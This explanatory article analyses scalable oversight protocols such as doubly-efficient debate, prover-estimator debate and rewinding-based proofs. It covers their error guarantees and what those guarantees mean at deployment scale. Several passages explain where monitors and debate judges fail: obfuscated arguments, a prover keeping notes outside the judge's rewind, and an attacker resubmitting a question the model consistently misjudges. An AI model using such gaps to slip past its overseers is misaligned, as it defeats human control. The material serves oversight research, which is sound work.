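# Turning constant-probability oversight guarantees into acceptable error rates at deployment scale

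## Guarantees that hold with constant probability, and what happens over millions of runs

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system under review. Researchers have proposed a number of oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a weaker judge, often with help from AI systems, decides whether to accept an AI system's answer or action. A few of these protocols come with mathematical proofs that, under certain assumptions, the judge reaches the right verdict on any single case with at least some fixed probability, such as 3/5. That is a real achievement where the judge alone could only guess, but it still allows a very high error rate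 for a system that needs millions of verdicts.

### Why a weaker judge needs a protocol

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, which is a matter of human judgment. Paying experts to read a whole contract to grade one output is too expensive, but they could check a sentence or two if they knew which ones to check.

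Debate is one way to find a statement that would change a judge's mind. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to win over a human judge. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

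The debate in this example follows a single line of argument, which each debater has an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. The judge therefore has little to read, and never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, prices and February temperatures. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for the problems debate can efficiently decide, the judge need inspect only on the order of log *n* bits of the debate when the input has *n* bits, so doubling the size of the problem adds only a small constant amount of reading. All of this depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

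### Oracle, completeness and soundness

To prove anything about a protocol, theorists need to model the human mathematically. They use an oracle, a source of basic judgments that the protocol can query but not look inside. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as a function that takes a question, written as a bit string, and returns 0 or 1. In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, the oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings, and it can be stochastic, meaning that the same question gets a "yes" with some probability rather than always or never. The stochastic version is more realistic because people disagree with each other and with themselves.

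An *instance* is one answer or action submitted to the protocol for a verdict. The protocol makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong or harmful instance, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct or harmless one. The *soundness error* is the probability of a false acceptance. The *completeness* is the probability that the protocol accepts a correct or harmless instance, so the probability of a false rejection is one minus the completeness.

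Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol by two numbers, *c* above 1/2 and *s* below it. If the instance is correct, an honest debater who argues for it wins acceptance with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does. If the instance is wrong, an honest debater who argues against it keeps the probability of acceptance at or below *s*, whatever the opponent does and however much computing time it has. They call *s* the "soundness", but "soundness error" is clearer because a larger *s* is worse. With a stochastic oracle, their protocol achieves *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5.

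This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds for every instance, and the probability comes only from the protocol's randomness, including the oracle's random answers. Even an adversary who picks the most treacherous contract possible gets it accepted with probability at most two in five. An average-case guarantee is weaker because it only limits the share of instances the protocol misjudges when they are drawn from a stated distribution. A protocol could meet it while failing on one particular instance every time. Even the worst-case guarantee requires the debater on the right side to play honestly and be capable enough to follow the prescribed strategy.

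### Why theorists are content with a constant gap

By a long-standing convention in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a randomised machine decides a yes-or-no problem if it outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the answer is yes and below 1/3 when the answer is no. This allows an error rate of nearly 1/3, which would alarm an engineer. Holland and colleagues use the same convention, with the probability taken over the machine's internal coin flips and the oracle's random responses.

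The choice of 1/3 as the error probability is arbitrary. Any constant below 1/2 defines the same class of efficiently solvable problems, because the error can be reduced by amplification, which means running the procedure several times on one instance and combining the verdicts, usually by majority vote. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of runs. With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a standard inequality caps it at *e*^(−*k*/18) after *k* independent runs, the same rate that *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives for repeated independent checks. Reducing the error from 1/3 to one in a billion therefore takes a few hundred repetitions, a minor difference to a theorist who wants to know which problems a weak judge can handle at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover the point in half a sentence, noting that the gap between 2/3 and 1/3 "as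 usual can be amplified by repeating the protocol multiple times".

Repetition is safe in the theory because the model defines each oracle response as an independent draw, even when the protocol asks the same question twice. It is not obvious that human judges behave this way. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes human biases as highly correlated across time and across judges. The constant gap therefore justifies repetition only under an assumption about the judge that nobody has to check while the work remains theoretical.

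### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a protocol runs once on each instance and a deployment contains *N* instances on which a given error could happen. For false acceptances, these are the harmful instances only, since nobody can falsely accept a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability of error on each. The expected number of errors is

*Np*,

and this holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that no error occurs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one error is

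1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Without independence, that formula fails, but we can still use the union bound. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is *Np* here. For two events, the probability that at least one happens equals the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so it cannot exceed the sum. Adding events one at a time extends this to any number.

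If a deployment has a million instances and 1,000 are harmful, a false acceptance rate of 2/5 lets about 400 harmful instances through. The table shows how many would get through at smaller rates.

| False acceptance rate *p* | Expected false acceptances among 1,000 harmful instances | Chance of at least one, if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 400 | practically certain | no information (*Np* exceeds 1) |
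| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | no information (*Np* equals 1) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of any false acceptance therefore needs *p* to be about 1 in 100,000, which is 40,000 times smaller than 2/5. This assumes the operator knows that only 1,000 instances are harmful. If the operator knows only that there are a million instances in total, the union bound has to cover all of them, and the required rate drops to 1 in 100 million.

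The union bound can be very loose when errors occur together. Suppose all 1,000 harmful instances exploit the same blind spot, and the protocol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having that blind spot and accepting them all. The expected number of false acceptances is still 0.01, but the chance of at least one is 1 in 100,000, compared with nearly 1% if the errors were independent. When a failure does happen, all 1,000 instances get through at once. Whether that is better or worse than scattered single failures depends on what the instances can do.

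False rejections also matter, because they discard useful work. With completeness 3/5, one pass of the protocol can reject up to two-fifths of the 999,000 harmless instances, or nearly 400,000. If it accepts harmless instances with probability 3/5 and harmful ones with probability 2/5, it accepts roughly 599,400 harmless instances and 400 harmful ones. This reduces the harmful share among accepted instances by only a third, from 0.1% to about 0.067%.

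A million is also a low figure for *N*. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Daniel Vaughan's *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign counted 774.7 million tool invocations in sampled traces of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from one week in June 2026. A tool invocation is a single action by which an AI agent runs commands or edits files. If one in a million of these were harmful, the sample would contain about 775 harmful actions, and a gate with a false acceptance rate of 2/5 would let about 310 of them through.

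### A verdict as a training signal, and a verdict as a gate

How much this matters depends on how the verdict is used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much research on scalable oversight uses it to produce training signals, whereas at deployment the overseer is often a person who must decide whether to accept a single answer. In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues use debates to train the debaters, and at test time the trained system can answer without a debate. The 2023 protocol continues to run after training, but without a human. The system accepts one model's output unless the other objects.

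In training, errors can average out. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever the protocol accepts its answer, and the protocol accepts correct answers with probability 3/5 and wrong ones with probability 2/5. Over a thousand correct answers and a thousand wrong ones, it rewards about 600 of the correct answers and 400 of the wrong ones. Training reinforces answers that earn more than the average, so it still pushes the model towards correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines *J* as the rate at which a checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In the paper's mathematical model of a common training method, wrong answers disappear over training when *J* is positive and become dominant when it is negative. As long as *J* stays positive, noise in the checker mainly changes the speed of learning. Experiments with a small model on Python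 tasks showed the same change in outcome at *J* = 0. For the debate protocol, *J* is 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5, which is small but positive.

Errors in the verdicts matter more when the training budget is finite. An error rate of 2/5 in both directions means that 40% of the verdicts are flipped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems with deliberately corrupted test results. On average, corruption of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one percentage point and 30% lowered it by about two, but performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one model reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In the same study, a different model collapsed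 at 30%. A model can therefore learn from verdicts that are correct with probability 3/5, but that error rate is close to the limit of what current training methods tolerate.

These results also concern random errors. Gupta and Joshi find that errors a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing a "python" trigger reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A worst-case guarantee, where it holds, rules out such a trigger, because no wrong answer can be accepted more than 2/5 of the time. Finding one would mean that the guarantee's assumptions had failed.

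Errors do not average out when a verdict acts as a gate, deciding whether a command runs or a payment goes out. Each false acceptance takes effect, and correct verdicts on other actions do not undo it. Such gates are already in wide use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action of the company's coding agent and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. At that 11% false acceptance rate, about 110 of every 1,000 such commands would go through. The rate is an average over one set of commands and does not limit how high the error rate could be on the worst-case command.

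Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% because their attention declined with volume, from about 17% caught early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Someone reviewing one important change is less likely to be fatigued than someone clicking through a sixtieth routine request.

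Anyone who wants to use a constant-probability protocol to check real actions therefore has to establish exactly what its proof covers, decide which errors the deployment can tolerate, and set a numerical error budget based on that decision. They then have to reduce the error rate by repeating the protocol, find where errors shared by all the runs stop repetition from helping, and show that the deployed system stays within the budget.

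## What published oversight protocols guarantee

A headline number such as 3/5 is only one part of a theorem about an oversight protocol. Its value in deployment depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What does the probability range over? It can be the protocol's own randomness (worst-case) or the choice of instance (average-case).
2. Who has to play well? Most proofs need at least one capable AI system that follows a prescribed strategy.
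3. What must be true of the oracle? A proof may need its answers to be independent, or always the same, and may also limit how strongly the task depends on them.
4. What comes out of a run that fails? It could be a wrong verdict that looks just like a right one, a rejection, or a low score in training.

The published protocols differ a lot on these points, even where their headline numbers look similar. In the debates below, an AI system called Alice defends a claim and another called Bob challenges it.

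### Doubly-efficient debate

In the simplest version of the 2023 protocol, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The task is a procedure with *T* steps, some of which query the oracle for a human judgment. Alice writes out what happens at every step, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step in her record is false, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. The right side therefore always wins, and the judge needs only a constant number of oracle queries however long the procedure is. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that if the judge's full check would fill a circuit of *C* logic gates, reading log *C* + 3 bits of the debate is enough, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

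The main theorem of the 2023 paper, Theorem 6.2, covers the stochastic oracle, whose answers are random. Alice now claims that the procedure would accept with probability at least 2/3, and the debate runs as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1. If the step asks for a human judgment, this is the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, which gives a uniformly random result as long as one of them drew honestly. If the result is at or below Alice's stated probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
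3. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability. The judge then puts the disputed question to the oracle many times. If the share of yes answers is close enough to Alice's probability, the judge accepts her claim, and otherwise rejects it.
4. If Bob never objects, the last bit of the record is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. Bob objects, so human raters judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

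How close it has to be depends on how sensitive the procedure is to changes in the oracle. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each oracle answer by at most δ changes the probability that the procedure accepts by less than *K*δ. *K* is about 1 for a procedure that asks one question and returns the answer, but it can be about 10 for one that asks ten questions and accepts only if all the answers are yes, because ten small drops in probability add up. In the worst case *K* grows in proportion to *T*, but the protocol saves the judge work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

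Let *D* be 150*K*, rounded up. The judge accepts Alice's probability if it is within 1/(4*D*) of the measured share. With *K* = 1 that tolerance is 1/600, so in the caffeine example the raters' share would have to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Measuring a share that precisely takes a lot of answers. The protocol prescribes

192 · *D*² · ln 100

samples. For *K* = 1 this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million human judgments to settle one objection. For *K* = 10 it is about 2 billion. The number is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the procedure.

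The required number of samples is so high partly because the proof uses a loose inequality. The proof needs the measured share to be within 1/(8*D*), here 1/1,200, of the true probability, with probability at least 49/50. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, guarantees this with about 3.3 million samples, still far more than any panel of raters could supply for each objection.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a version of the theorem written for the proof-checking program Lean, also uses different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formalised constants. Lean has checked that the protocol is correct and how many oracle queries each player makes. The formalisation does not cover memory use, and it replaces the joint coin flip with outside randomness. A machine-checked proof removes doubt about the algebra, but it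 cannot establish that human answers are independent draws, because the theorem assumes they are.

The proof also shows where 3/5 and 2/5 come from. If the claim is correct, the human procedure that the debate imitates accepts with probability at least 2/3. Small errors in Alice's probabilities lower this by at most 1/150, and allowing for unlucky samples multiplies the result by (49/50)². This leaves about 0.634, which is above 3/5. If the claim is wrong, the human procedure accepts with probability at most 1/3, and the protocol adds at most 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, which brings the total to 2/5. Five-sixths of this soundness error therefore comes from the human procedure. Even if that procedure never accepted a wrong claim, these constants would give a bound of 1/15.

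Under this worst-case guarantee, the honest debater must tell the truth and also know the human answer probabilities to within a small fraction of a percentage point. In the proof, it estimates them by sampling, which takes about 50 million samples at each step for *K* = 1 and a thousand-step procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect real models to predict human answers from their training instead, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. When a run fails, it outputs an ordinary verdict that nothing marks as wrong.

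### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument. For a large software change, she would have to document why every piece of the code works. In a recursive debate, Alice instead splits her claim into subclaims, the debaters pick one, and she splits that one in turn, until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

Recursion has a weakness that researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so they know that one of these subclaims must be false. But to find out which one, they would have to factor the number, which neither can do. If Bob has to choose an interval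 to challenge, he will almost certainly choose one where Alice is right.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false subclaim, only to say how likely each one is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
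3. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She can also call it about right and bet nothing.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats for *d* levels, until a person judges the last claim directly.

At each level, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she bet, and loses if they conflict in the opposite direction. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. The stakes grow with each level, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late recovers all her earlier losses.

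In the example of the large number, suppose exactly one of 100 intervals contains a factor. Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability of 99%. If she picks one at random and bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, and betting the other way also averages zero. She could profit only by knowing where the factor is.

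The general proof shows that for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob not much larger than Alice whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. It constructs this Bob by gradient descent, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could still exploit them. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody can compute in practice, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. His size also grows in proportion to 4^*q* when Alice makes *q* subclaims at a time, so *q* has to stay small.

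Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. In the discussion of the blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that if Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she may make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one with limited sensitivity. An argument has sensitivity ρ if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε. Without a limit on ρ, Bob could be badly wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would have no bet worth making. With a limit, an honest Alice can expect to earn more than one who often lies, by an amount of order 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. In a naive recursive debate where Bob picks one of *q* subclaims at random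 at each level, the gap is 1/*q*^*d*. With ten subclaims at a time, five levels and ρ = 4, the gap is of order 1/1,000 for the stable argument and 1/100,000 for the naive debate. A larger gap becomes visible after fewer training debates.

The accuracy guarantee is average-case only and applies to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can. In that equilibrium, if Alice can nearly always find stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer, she answers correctly on more than 1 − 5ε of the input distribution. With ε = 0.01, she could be wrong on nearly 5% of inputs, or about 50,000 in a million.

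These figures come from the July 2026 revision of the paper, which corrected an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The earlier version gave an honest Alice a payoff of about 1/*n* for an input of *n* bits, and correct answers on more than 1 − 4ε of the distribution. It also assumed that ρ was below 1, so that errors shrank on the way from subclaims to conclusion. That assumption applied to conditional probabilities, which are Bob's estimates for each subclaim given how the previous ones turned out. The revised argument uses marginal probabilities, which describe each subclaim on its own. Subclaims that are each 99% likely can all fail together in the same 1% of cases, and the conclusion may then fail in those cases too, so ρ can no longer be below 1. The acknowledgements credit Lean with exposing gaps in the second author's understanding of earlier proofs. Anyone who bases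 a safety argument on a recent theorem should check which version they are citing and whether it has been machine-verified.

Researchers disagree about how much the stability condition matters. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs it to be useful but not to be safe. If an honest Alice has no stable argument, she may fail to win with a true answer, but a lying Alice still gains nothing. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, replied that the problem had always been about honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She said the new protocol does not solve her original examples. She also noted that the stability condition, as it stood in 2025, excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

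One way to obtain stability is to decide each claim by a vote over many pieces of evidence. Safety then also depends on the pieces of evidence being independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not check this.

### Debate with a limit on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, handles the same class of problems with a worst-case guarantee. Its protocol takes its name from fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory that plays the role of ρ. In this protocol, Bob samples subclaims instead of estimating probabilities:

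1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance combines these values, and Alice loses at once if the result does not match her claim.
2. Bob computes the sensitivity ρ of the rule at the values Alice gave. If it exceeds a preset limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that he computes from the rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
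4. After *d* levels a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if the judgment matches what she said.

To compute ρ, Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that make the sum over all subclaims as small as possible, and that sum is ρ. He then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors are enough to overturn it, so their weights total at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

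Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. As the number of papers grows, with two-thirds of them in favour, ρ approaches 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by opening one of the 66 papers at random, even if he doesn't know which papers are weak.

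If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it and ρ is 50. If the claim needed all 99 papers to be right, ρ would be 99, and Bob could do no better than pick papers at random. With a limit of 4 on ρ, Alice would lose both debates even if she were telling the truth. The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments, including correct ones, and an honest Alice has to find a less fragile one.

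The chance of 1/ρ applies at each of the *d* levels, so a false claim loses with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so winning a single run is weak evidence that a claim is true. A true claim always wins if Alice has an argument within the limit and can answer all its subclaims, so the right rule is to run the protocol many times and reject the claim if Alice loses even once. A majority vote would not help, because a false claim may win most of the runs. The number of runs needed is of order ρ^*d*, times a factor that depends on the target error rate.

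No protocol could do much better under the same assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if every step of an argument with *d* levels has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker who makes *m* oracle queries can tell a true conclusion from a suitably chosen false one with an advantage of at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right at least 99% of the time with ρ = 4 and five levels, the checker needs at least 0.98 × 1,024 queries, or just over 1,000. This count includes Bob's oracle queries as well as the judge's. The bound assumes that every question at the bottom of the argument is different, and that human judgment is a black box with no structure to exploit.

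In theory, honesty is also easier to train for here than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, because each player has one honest strategy that works against any opponent.

### Proofs with a single AI system

All these debates need a capable and honest system arguing for the correct answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops that requirement for some tasks, so that one untrusted system, the prover, has to convince the judge on its own. Earlier work showed that this is impossible for tasks in general, because a conclusion could depend on every oracle answer, and the judge would have to check them all. The paper therefore requires either an oracle with a special algebraic structure or a robust task. A task is robust at level ε if its output stays the same when a fraction ε of the oracle answers change.

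Robustness makes spot checks effective because a prover with a false conclusion has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. If ε is 1%, a judge who checks 110 random answers misses every false one with probability below 0.99^110, or about 1/3. The rest of the protocol prevents the prover from changing its record after seeing which answers the judge will check. Some versions do this with cryptography and are secure only against provers with limited computing power.

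*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the judge controlling the machine that runs the prover. The judge saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The prover can always prove a true output, and a false one gets through with probability (the soundness error) at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. An experiment with an image classifier as the oracle ran the protocol at a soundness error of 2^(−40), less than one in a trillion. The judge made a median of about 76 oracle queries, while the largest task contained 67 million. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the judge does not rewind.

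In all the protocols so far, the oracle's answers define what is correct, whereas *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. An organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts might check one of its *J* requirements at random, which exposes a bad schedule with probability at least 1/*J* if the organiser makes no mistake. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold, or rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out. The chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, whatever the AI system does, provided that whoever applies the method supplies a trustworthy bound on how often the human checker errs.

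### Random errors and fixed errors

What an operator can gain by repeating a protocol depends on whether its guarantee is worst-case or average-case. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that one run gives the wrong verdict on instance *x*. If the runs are independent, the error of a majority vote on *x* approaches 0 as the number of runs grows when *e*(*x*) is below 1/2, and approaches 1 when *e*(*x*) is above 1/2. The table applies this to three hypothetical protocols.

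| Errors in a single run | Average error, one run | Majority of three runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of error on every instance | 5% | 0.7% | approaches 0 |
| Always wrong on 5% of instances, never on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% chance of error on 5% of instances, none on the rest | 3% | 3.2% | approaches 5% |

All three protocols satisfy an average-case guarantee of 95% accuracy. Repetition nearly eliminates the errors of the first, has no effect on the second, and makes the third less accurate. A worst-case error bound of 2/5 in both directions rules out the second and third, because it keeps *e*(*x*) below 1/2 for every instance.

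In prover-estimator debate, the errors that remain at equilibrium may well recur on the same questions. If training has left Alice with wrong answers to some set of questions, rerunning a debate only puts the same question to the same model. The size of that set is also measured under the theorem's distribution of questions. Users may ask other kinds of questions, and an attacker who finds one question in the set can submit it repeatedly.

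Repetition also fails to strengthen a worst-case guarantee on inputs where its assumptions fail. If Bob cannot follow an argument about tax law, he will not follow it on later runs either. If people consistently misjudge a question, every run will reproduce the misjudgment, and it will count as correct under the theorems that define truth by the oracle's answers.

### The protocols compared

| Protocol | Guarantee | What the probability ranges over | Who must play well | Conditions on oracle and task | Output of a failed run |
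|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | The right side always wins | Nothing, since there is no randomness | The debater on the right side | Same answer every time | None while the assumptions hold |
| Doubly-efficient debate, random answers | Accepts correct claims with probability at least 3/5 and wrong ones with at most 2/5 | Coin flips and oracle answers, for every instance | The debater on the right side | Independent answers; *K*-Lipschitz procedure | A wrong verdict that looks like any other |
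| Prover-estimator debate | Correct on more than 1 − 5ε of inputs at equilibrium | The choice of instance | Alice, and a Bob who responds well to her strategy | Fixed answers; stable arguments for true claims | A wrong answer from Alice; in training, a low average payoff |
| Fractional-block-sensitivity debate | True claims always win; false ones lose with probability at least ρ^(−*d*) | Bob's random choices, for every instance | Alice if the claim is true, Bob if it is false | Fixed answers; sensitivity at most ρ at each level | A win for a false claim |
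| Single-prover proof | False acceptance only with a small probability | The judge's random choices, for every instance | The prover, if the claim is true | Robust task, or an oracle with algebraic structure | A false acceptance |
| Rewindable single-prover proof | True outputs always accepted; false ones with probability at most 1/3 | The judge's random choices, for every instance | The prover, if the claim is true | Robust task; no memory outside the judge's control | A false acceptance |
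| Human–LLM deliberation | False acceptance below a chosen level | Random checks and human slips, for every claim | The human checker, within a known error rate; the AI system if the claim is true | No oracle; a known chance that each check exposes a false claim | A false acceptance, or rejection of a true claim after a failed check or when rounds run out |

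## Deciding which errors can be tolerated

If used to screen real actions, any of these protocols is likely to let some harmful ones through and block some harmless ones. Before setting a target for either error rate, an operator needs to know what a single error would do. Wrongly approving a $20 refund and wrongly approving the publication of a customer database each count as one false acceptance, but the refund costs $20, while the published data can't be made secret again.

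Four questions help to separate such cases:

1. How soon would someone notice the error?
2. Could they undo it, and at what cost?
3. Would later correct decisions outweigh it?
4. How many similar decisions would the system make before anyone could correct its behaviour?

The answers sometimes conflict. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, but most wrong emails do little harm. A bug in a billing script is easy to fix, but it may overcharge thousands of people if nobody notices it for a year. Later correct decisions outweigh an error when only the total matters, as with training rewards, but keeping other passwords secret doesn't reduce the harm from a leaked one.

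Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These roughly 8,000 calls are few enough to check much more carefully than the rest. The groups of calls with the highest risk scores included moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and retrieving patients' medical records, though some of these may have been simulations. Claude classified each call on its own, so the figure excludes harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking calls.

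Anthropic's coding agent decides which actions need checking before any classifier runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the check, because the user can review them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

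### Christiano's low-stakes condition

Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The formal version uses two quantities:

- *D* is the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that the system behaves well from then on.
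- *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before its operator can retrain it on the results.

*Dk* is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining changes its behaviour. Stakes are low when *Dk* is small compared with the total value at stake.

Because the system is assumed to behave well afterwards, *D* includes only damage that later decisions cannot repair. Deleting a file that has a backup gives a small *D*, because a well-behaved system would restore the file. Deleting the only copy gives a *D* equal to the file's full value.

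Suppose an agent approves refunds of up to $100 and its operator retrains it after every 100 decisions. Then *Dk* is $10,000, a loss that a large retailer would barely notice but that might put a small shop out of business. An operator can therefore lower the stakes without improving the AI system, by capping the damage from each decision or retraining sooner.

Scale increases *k*, because *k* has to include the decisions of every copy of the system. Researchers counted 774.7 million tool calls in one week of GitHub Copilot traces. At that volume, with weekly retraining and a *D* of one cent, *Dk* would be about $7.7 million.

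Low-stakes decisions can still add up to great harm. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards make every big change slow, but the situation still deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans cannot understand. Retraining helps only if someone can tell that these small changes are bad.

### Why a constant error rate keeps adding up

The *regret* of a system is the difference between the total value that a perfectly aligned system would have achieved and what the actual system achieved. To bound it over *T* decisions, let *V*ₜ be the expected outcome if the actual system makes the first *t* decisions and an aligned one makes the rest. The regret is *V*₀ − *V*_T, which is the same as

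(*V*₀ − *V*₁) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂) + … + (*V*_(T−1) − *V*_T).

Each bracket is the damage from one decision, so none is larger than *D*, and retraining makes the later brackets smaller. If the training objective is perfect, the goal is to keep the total within O(*Dk*√*T*), meaning at most a constant times *Dk*√*T*. The total still grows, but the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

The mathematics guarantees this only for convex losses, where the error surface is bowl-shaped and training cannot get stuck in a local dip. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly because he thinks any practical alignment method must already make the aligned model nearly as easy to find as an unaligned one.

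A debate is not a perfect objective, because its judge sometimes rewards wrong answers. Suppose that even a well-trained system errs in a share ε' of cases for this reason. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a bound for this situation. With *D* for the damage, it is

O(*Dk*√*T* + *D*ε'*T*).

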